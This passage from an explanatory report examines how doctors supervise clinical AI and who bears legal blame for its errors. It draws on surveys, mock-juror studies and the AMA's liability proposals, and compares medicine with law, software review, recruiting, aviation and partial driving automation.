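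Many hospitals do some monitoring. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. In a federal survey for 2024, about four in five hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after installation. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and "monitored" could mean anything from a monthly comparison with outcomes to one meeting a year.

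Monitoring also has to keep up with changes to the tool. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that once a hospital or state has accepted an AI system, its vendor may make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original got. The FDA is poorly placed to provide the missing scrutiny. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main review units left in early 2025 through layoffs and resignations. Their work had included checking whether devices' performance got worse over time.

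## Surveys of trust and mock trials of blame

Monitoring can show a hospital how well a tool performs overall, but a doctor deciding whether to override it for one patient also has to consider who will take the blame if the decision turns out badly. Surveys measure how much doctors and patients say they trust medical AI, and mock trials test whom people blame when a diagnosis is wrong.

### What doctors and patients say

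In the AMA's November 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 US physicians, 66% said they used health AI, but only 35% said their enthusiasm for it exceeded their concerns. At least 31% therefore used it without being more enthusiastic than concerned. When the AMA asked which regulatory step would most increase their trust, 47% chose more oversight.

Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2025* surveyed 2,206 doctors and nurses in 109 countries, and about two thirds said they would trust an AI tool more if it automatically cited references. But in Chanda's dermatology experiment, physicians who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer.

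Patients' answers about trusting medical AI depend heavily on the question. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,039 US adults, of whom 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Knowing more about AI made no clear difference, but people who trusted the health system in general were more willing to trust it with AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, also from 2023, that asked 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries about AI in health care more generally, and 57.6% had a positive view. Nearly three quarters wanted a physician to lead decisions even if this made those decisions slightly less accurate. Far more people have used AI since then, so these attitudes may have changed.

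Little evidence suggests that stated trust predicts reliance. It did not among the physicians Vinas and colleagues tested, or in the complacency experiment that Lee and See cite. Doctors answer surveys about AI in general, but they decide whether to rely on a particular output during a busy day. Surveys may help predict which tools doctors will agree to install, but they are a poor predictor of whether those doctors will catch errors.

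Doctors also disagree about who should be responsible for a tool's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version left out AI, and the others varied whether the AI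 had detected the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rate.

The table gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient in four of the versions. The figures come mainly from a summary by 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 64–65% |
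| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the mock trials, radiologists who missed an abnormality after overriding a correct AI flag were blamed clearly more than those who missed it working alone. Radiologists whose AI had missed it too were blamed about as much as those without AI, since the 6-point difference in the brain-bleed case could easily be chance.

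The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of AI-cleared scans that turn out to be abnormal. If the AI rarely clears an abnormal scan but cleared this one, the abnormality was probably hard to see, which helps excuse the radiologist. The drop is large for the brain bleed, but for lung cancer it could be due to chance.

Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also more lenient towards radiologists who had overridden a correct flag, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This makes sense, because even an accurate tool can give mostly false alarms, and a jury sees only the correct flag, not the many false ones that the same radiologist correctly dismissed.

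Hindsight makes jurors more likely to blame a radiologist for a missed abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors have had an abnormality pointed out and can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the flag is further evidence that the specialist had a warning at the time.

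Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, attributes the results partly to a public assumption that AI is never wrong. Such an assumption would be odd given surveys in which most people doubt hospitals will use AI responsibly. Jurors may instead punish doctors for ignoring any warning that proves correct. An extra version in which a human colleague raised the alarm could have distinguished between these explanations, but none of the five included this.

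### Whether reading twice reduces blame

The Brown team and colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged a bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist called the scan normal. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

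In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points, so reading twice does affect how people judge the radiologist. The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so reading twice may remove the extra blame that AI brings but not reduce blame any further.

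The patient did just as badly in both versions of the case. Jurors gave the radiologist credit for being careful, but care that persuades a jury doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Schlicker and colleagues found no sign in their heart-sound experiment that answering first helped people resist wrong advice. A hospital that pays for the extra time double-reading takes could end up doing more to protect its radiologists from blame than to protect its patients.

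In a related 2026 experiment using short invented cases, people blamed the hospital more for a missed diagnosis when AI was involved, unless the doctor had worked with the AI interactively. Like the double-reading result, this suggests that people care how the doctor used the tool as well as whether the diagnosis was right.

### Why deferring can be the safer choice for the doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) reports similar results from an experiment on treatment. In it, 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who received AI advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's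 perceived liability, even though the doctor then gave the standard treatment. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* concludes that doctors who follow unusual AI advice are probably safer from lawsuits than many believe.

In some countries, experts appointed by the court decide such cases instead of lay jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) extended the research to these legal systems in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* and also concluded that following AI advice can reduce liability.

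These findings give doctors a reason to act on flags they believe are false. In the earlier thyroid example, the AI flagged 116 of the nodules the doctor considered benign, and 18 of those were cancer. If the doctor orders a biopsy for all 116, 98 patients have a needless procedure. That might still be the right policy, depending on how dangerous the 18 cancers are. But a needless biopsy seldom leads to a lawsuit, while a delayed diagnosis with an overridden flag on file easily could. A doctor worried about being sued will therefore order the biopsies whether or not they are good for patients. Bernstein calls this "defensive medicine" and warns that the extra scans and examinations raise costs and make patients anxious.

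*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer can find a flag that the doctor dismissed years earlier. The article also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

The mock trials don't show that doctors are legally safer without AI, because AI can also reduce the number of cancers they miss. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 100 lung cancers, all of which go to court, and loses about 65 of the cases. If an AI had flagged 60 of those cancers and the radiologist had accepted 45 of the flags, that would leave 15 cancers with overridden flags and 40 that both missed. At the rates in the mock trials, the radiologist would lose about 12 of the 15 cases and 26 of the 40, or 38 in total. Jurors are harsher when the radiologist overrode a correct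 flag, but there are far fewer cases overall. The radiologist would lose more cases with AI only by accepting fewer than about 10 of the 60 correct flags.

### How far mock verdicts predict real ones

Mock jurors read a short summary, while real jurors may spend days listening to expert witnesses for both sides and then have to agree on a verdict. A defence lawyer would presumably tell them about the AI's false alarms, so the versions that included an error rate may be closer to a real trial than the widely quoted 72.9% and 78.7%. Many malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The differences between versions are therefore better evidence than the percentages, which a hospital should not treat as its chance of losing.

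Real court judgments are too rare to check these results. Healthcare Brew reported in April 2025 that there had been no notable malpractice suits over AI, and Bettelheim's experts still saw few established precedents in November 2026. Lawsuits over new imaging technology have often taken years to appear. In Cook County, Illinois, the first suit came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI, according to Berlin's figures. The lack of AI cases so far is therefore weak evidence that doctors face little legal risk.

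In Alabama, a patient's family brought a wrongful death suit involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Mock trials that test only whether the radiologist is at fault can't capture this kind of dispute between defendants.

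### The AMA's call for protection

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants injured patients to seek compensation from the developer or vendor instead. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to be required to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

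Some of the American Medical Association's (AMA's) demands were already in an earlier policy, reported by Nashville Medical News. Under that policy, whoever mandates the use of AI should bear the liability, and developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures. The AMA's newer demands address how contracts can shift costs. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, its framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses.

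The AMA's best argument is about errors that no doctor could reasonably catch. An AI might make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what information it used. Blaming the doctor in such a case encourages unnecessary tests without making the next patient safer.

But a liability shield could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, points out that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the product caused the harm. The defendants may also blame one another. If the Alabama developer's contract had protected it and a new law had protected the doctors, the family might have recovered nothing. Mandatory insurance ensures that a company can pay damages, but the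 patient still has to prove that the company is liable.

Legal protection could also lead doctors to check less. In the earlier example of a one-minute check, a doctor who considers a missed error as bad as losing 600 minutes keeps checking until the tool's error rate falls to about 0.2%. If most of those 600 minutes reflect fear of a lawsuit, and legal protection reduces the total to 60, checking stops being worth the doctor's time at an error rate of about 2%. Conscience would limit this effect, which would be largest for tools that are good but not quite reliable enough to use unchecked.

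The proposal also fits poorly with the AMA's other positions. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association insists humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced. It is hard to argue both that patients need a physician's judgement as a safeguard and that the physician should not be held responsible when that safeguard fails. The positions are compatible if the shield covers only errors that careful review would have missed, but then a court has to decide what counted as careful review.

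Others in the industry disagree about who should bear the burden. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, thinks courts are well equipped to settle these questions, though she expects this to take time and early decisions to be inconsistent.

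A doctor's protection would depend largely on what "used as intended" means. If a developer instructs doctors to verify every output independently, a doctor who skims a draft has not used the tool as intended and gets no protection. Developers would then have a reason to demand more checking than anyone has time for, because that would shift liability back to the doctor.

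## Evidence from law, software, aviation and driving

Lawyers, programmers, pilots and drivers are also responsible for work that a machine has done. Some of them can catch or fix errors more easily than doctors can, because a lawyer can look up a citation in seconds and a programmer can often undo a mistake. If errors still get through in those fields, the effort of checking can't fully explain them.

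### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, now keeps a public database of similar court decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. The number fell 19% between the first and third quarters even though lawyers were using AI more.

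Charlotin credits better AI models and thinks invented citations are not a major problem. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate at which eight generations of ChatGPT invented them. Both findings could be right if lawyers have moved to tools that look up real cases, or have started checking citations. The database can't settle this because, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it generally includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed.

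Anyone can check whether a case exists, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. But most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer, and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Some lawyers didn't know at first either, and several told judges they had taken the chatbot for something like a legal database, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). That excuse has become less believable, but Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training.

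Large numbers explain some of this persistence. If lawyers checked 99.9% of a million AI-assisted filings, they would still leave 1,000 unchecked.

Checking that a cited case exists catches only the crudest error. A real case may not support the argument, and finding that out means reading it. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. *Who Checks the Citations?* found that misrepresented content was the hardest error for automated checkers to detect. The best checker scored 68.8% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall.

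Some judges require lawyers to certify that they have reviewed AI-written text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) objects that a certificate shows only that a review took place, and that lawyers have no evidence about where a particular tool tends to fail. So they have to check everything or guess where to look.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers, where net value is the time AI saves minus the time spent verifying its output. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so the more work they give to AI, the more they must verify by hand.

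Suppose AI saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 30 citations. Confirming that each case exists takes one minute per case, which reduces the saving to two and a half hours. If the lawyer instead spends eight minutes reading each case to see whether it supports the argument, the checking takes four hours and the lawyer loses an hour overall. But a careful lawyer working without AI would have read most of those cases too, so only the additional checking should count against the tool.

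In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that the argument rests on no new data and that lawyers can choose the tasks where AI helps. Medicine has better evidence on this question. In the randomised trial of AI scribes, one product saved doctors a little time after any checking they did, and the other saved almost none. Yuvaraj's phrase "often negligible" fairly describes those results, though some doctors may have checked less than they should.

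### How much AI-written code people review

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which someone else can review before the project adopts it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, and AI alone had reviewed most of the others. People took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

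People review human-written code about as rarely, so the low rate for AI-written code is not necessarily a sign of neglect. In projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Their comments did differ, as about a quarter of those on AI-written work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of those on human-written work.

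In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that, among changes that projects had adopted, the share of AI-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the AI's pull requests, the only person to look was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

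Individual reviewers seem to become more lenient toward AI-written code over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over seven months. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

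Yu and colleagues think habit explains their results better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who had only learned that the code was good would have kept inspecting it as closely. This argument is doubtful because better code needs fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. Although the study is good evidence that scrutiny changes with experience, its evidence that reviewers become too lax is weak.

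### What tests catch and why reversal matters

Programmers write automated tests, a safeguard that medicine mostly lacks. A test runs the program and compares the result with the right answer. It takes effort to write but almost none to run again, and it checks the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first. Because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, errors can become rarer without becoming harder to catch.

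Automated tests catch only the mistakes they were written to detect. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. According to The Decoder, four developers reviewed 296 changes, and many of the rejected ones failed to fix the underlying problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents would probably do better.

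AI reviewers have a similar weakness. In small experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI found every planted textbook bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that broke an unwritten industry rule, such as how insurers divide up a yearly premium. Medicine also has many unwritten rules, including local ones about which patients a ward can safely take.

Programmers can tolerate missed errors partly because they can usually restore the previous version. Suppose a faulty update gives one user in 100 a wrong result. If a company releases it to all million users, it harms 10,000 people. If the company first releases it to 1% of users, spots the fault and restores the old version, it harms 100. Some software errors cause permanent damage, such as leaked passwords or deleted data without a backup, but most do not.

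Programmers report the same dilemma as doctors. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026), 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. In the same survey, 38% said that reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

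### Recruiters with a better AI

The incentive model predicts that people try less hard when their AI improves. Before today's LLMs existed, Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés. As Collins recounts, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. Only the recruiters with the worse AI got better at working with it over time.

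No replication of Dell'Acqua's experiment appears to have been published, although the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still counts it among its foundational research. In the online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on accuracy. Both experiments therefore provide some evidence that people can make less effort when they use AI, but the evidence that a better AI makes the final decisions worse comes mainly from Dell'Acqua's.

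### Pilots who mostly watch

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that errors in manual flying were increasing, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. In a simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), 16 airline pilots had kept their skill at handling the controls fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. If medicine is similar, doctors' practice sessions without AI should cover diagnosis as well as procedures.

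Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has collected these reports since 1976 and cannot punish pilots. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Pilots therefore report problems they would otherwise hide, but the reports don't measure how common those problems are, because reporting is voluntary.

Aircraft certification limits equipment failures that would destroy an airliner to about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers rely on analysis and backup systems instead.

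A safety analysis can go wrong when it relies on a person as the backup. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment in 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the aircraft's tail. But its simulator tests left out the other alarms that the same sensor fault would set off in the cockpit, so pilots were tested under easier conditions than they would face in flight.

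Flying has become much safer over this period. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from manual practice, reporting or certification.

### Drivers who supervise the car

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes, which killed three people, involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In both, the car hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked. In each case, the driver of the car ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicle.

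Ford's system used a camera to monitor the driver. In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. He spent the rest looking at the car's central screen. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning, so the system classed him as attentive.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver looking ahead, but she was probably using a phone. Investigators recreated her position in another car and found that the system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. She was also impaired and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so automation was only part of the cause. Ford pointed out in its reply, quoted by Shepardson, that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers.

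The NTSB had blamed over-reliance in every earlier crash of this kind that it investigated. But crash reports are poor evidence of how often drivers stop paying attention, because nobody investigates the journeys that end safely. The NTSB therefore also cites a comparison by an insurers' research institute, which found that BMW and Nissan models with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Those cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. Automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver has failed to, does reduce crashes. Partial automation instead requires the driver to step in when the system fails.

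Driving is closer than most medical work to the task that worried Bainbridge. A driver may see nothing wrong for months and then have two seconds to react. The crashes are therefore a better guide to how doctors might supervise a background system that stays silent when it misses something, such as a sepsis alert, than to how they check draft notes.

### How medicine compares

| Field | Cost of a check | Speed of feedback | Can people undo an error? | Who bears the harm |
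|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Seconds to find a case, much longer to read it | Days to months | Often, by correcting the filing | Client, opponent and court, and sometimes the lawyer |
| Software | Almost nothing for a test, more for a human review | Seconds to months | Usually | Users and the company |
| Recruitment | Minutes per résumé | Months, or never for a rejected applicant | Seldom | Applicants and the employer |
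| Airline flying | Constant attention | Usually seconds or minutes | Only before the crash | Passengers and the pilots |
| Partial driving automation | Constant attention | Seconds | Only before the crash | The driver and other road users |
| Medicine | Seconds for a dose, many minutes for a diagnosis | Minutes to years, or never | Yes for a draft, often not for a treatment or delay | Mostly the patient |

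Medical errors vary unusually widely in how easy they are to catch. A wrong dose in a draft prescription is like a software bug, since a computer can catch it and a doctor can correct it before anyone is hurt. A missed cancer is more like rejecting a good applicant, because whoever made the mistake may never find out.

Courts also have an advantage that the table leaves out, because the opposing side gains from finding a false citation and may have the time to look. Patients have nobody in that position until something goes badly enough for them to hire a lawyer. Auditing a sample of AI-written notes is a weaker substitute for this check.

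Automated tests like those used in programming also work in medicine wherever software has something definite to compare the AI's output with. Software can check every dose against the pharmacy's limits and every cited paper against a medical library. It could also highlight each abbreviation that an AI has expanded, since doctors in the children's emergency department missed most of the wrong expansions. Like a programmer's tests, these checks would miss omissions, such as a patient's complaint left out of the note.

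Releasing updates in stages also carries over to medicine. A hospital can try a new version on one ward before installing it everywhere. This would help with errors that are common and show up quickly, such as wrong doses, but not with missed cancers that take two years to appear. Confidential reporting needs no new technology, only a promise not to punish people for honest mistakes. If a hospital also counts how often staff use a tool, it can use the reports to roughly estimate error rates.

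The 737 MAX and BlueCruise show the risk of relying on a person as a safeguard without measuring what that person catches in real conditions. A hospital that treats scrolling to the bottom of a note as proof of review is relying on the same kind of evidence as a driver-monitoring system that registers a 0.4-second glance as attention.

Emergency braking suggests that for some medical tasks, it would be better for the doctor to decide first and for the AI to alert them only when it detects a danger. If the AI misses something, the patient is then no worse off than without it, provided that doctors don't become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes. AI Consult works roughly this way in Kenya, but its red alerts were far more frequent than emergency braking, and clinicians could dismiss them.
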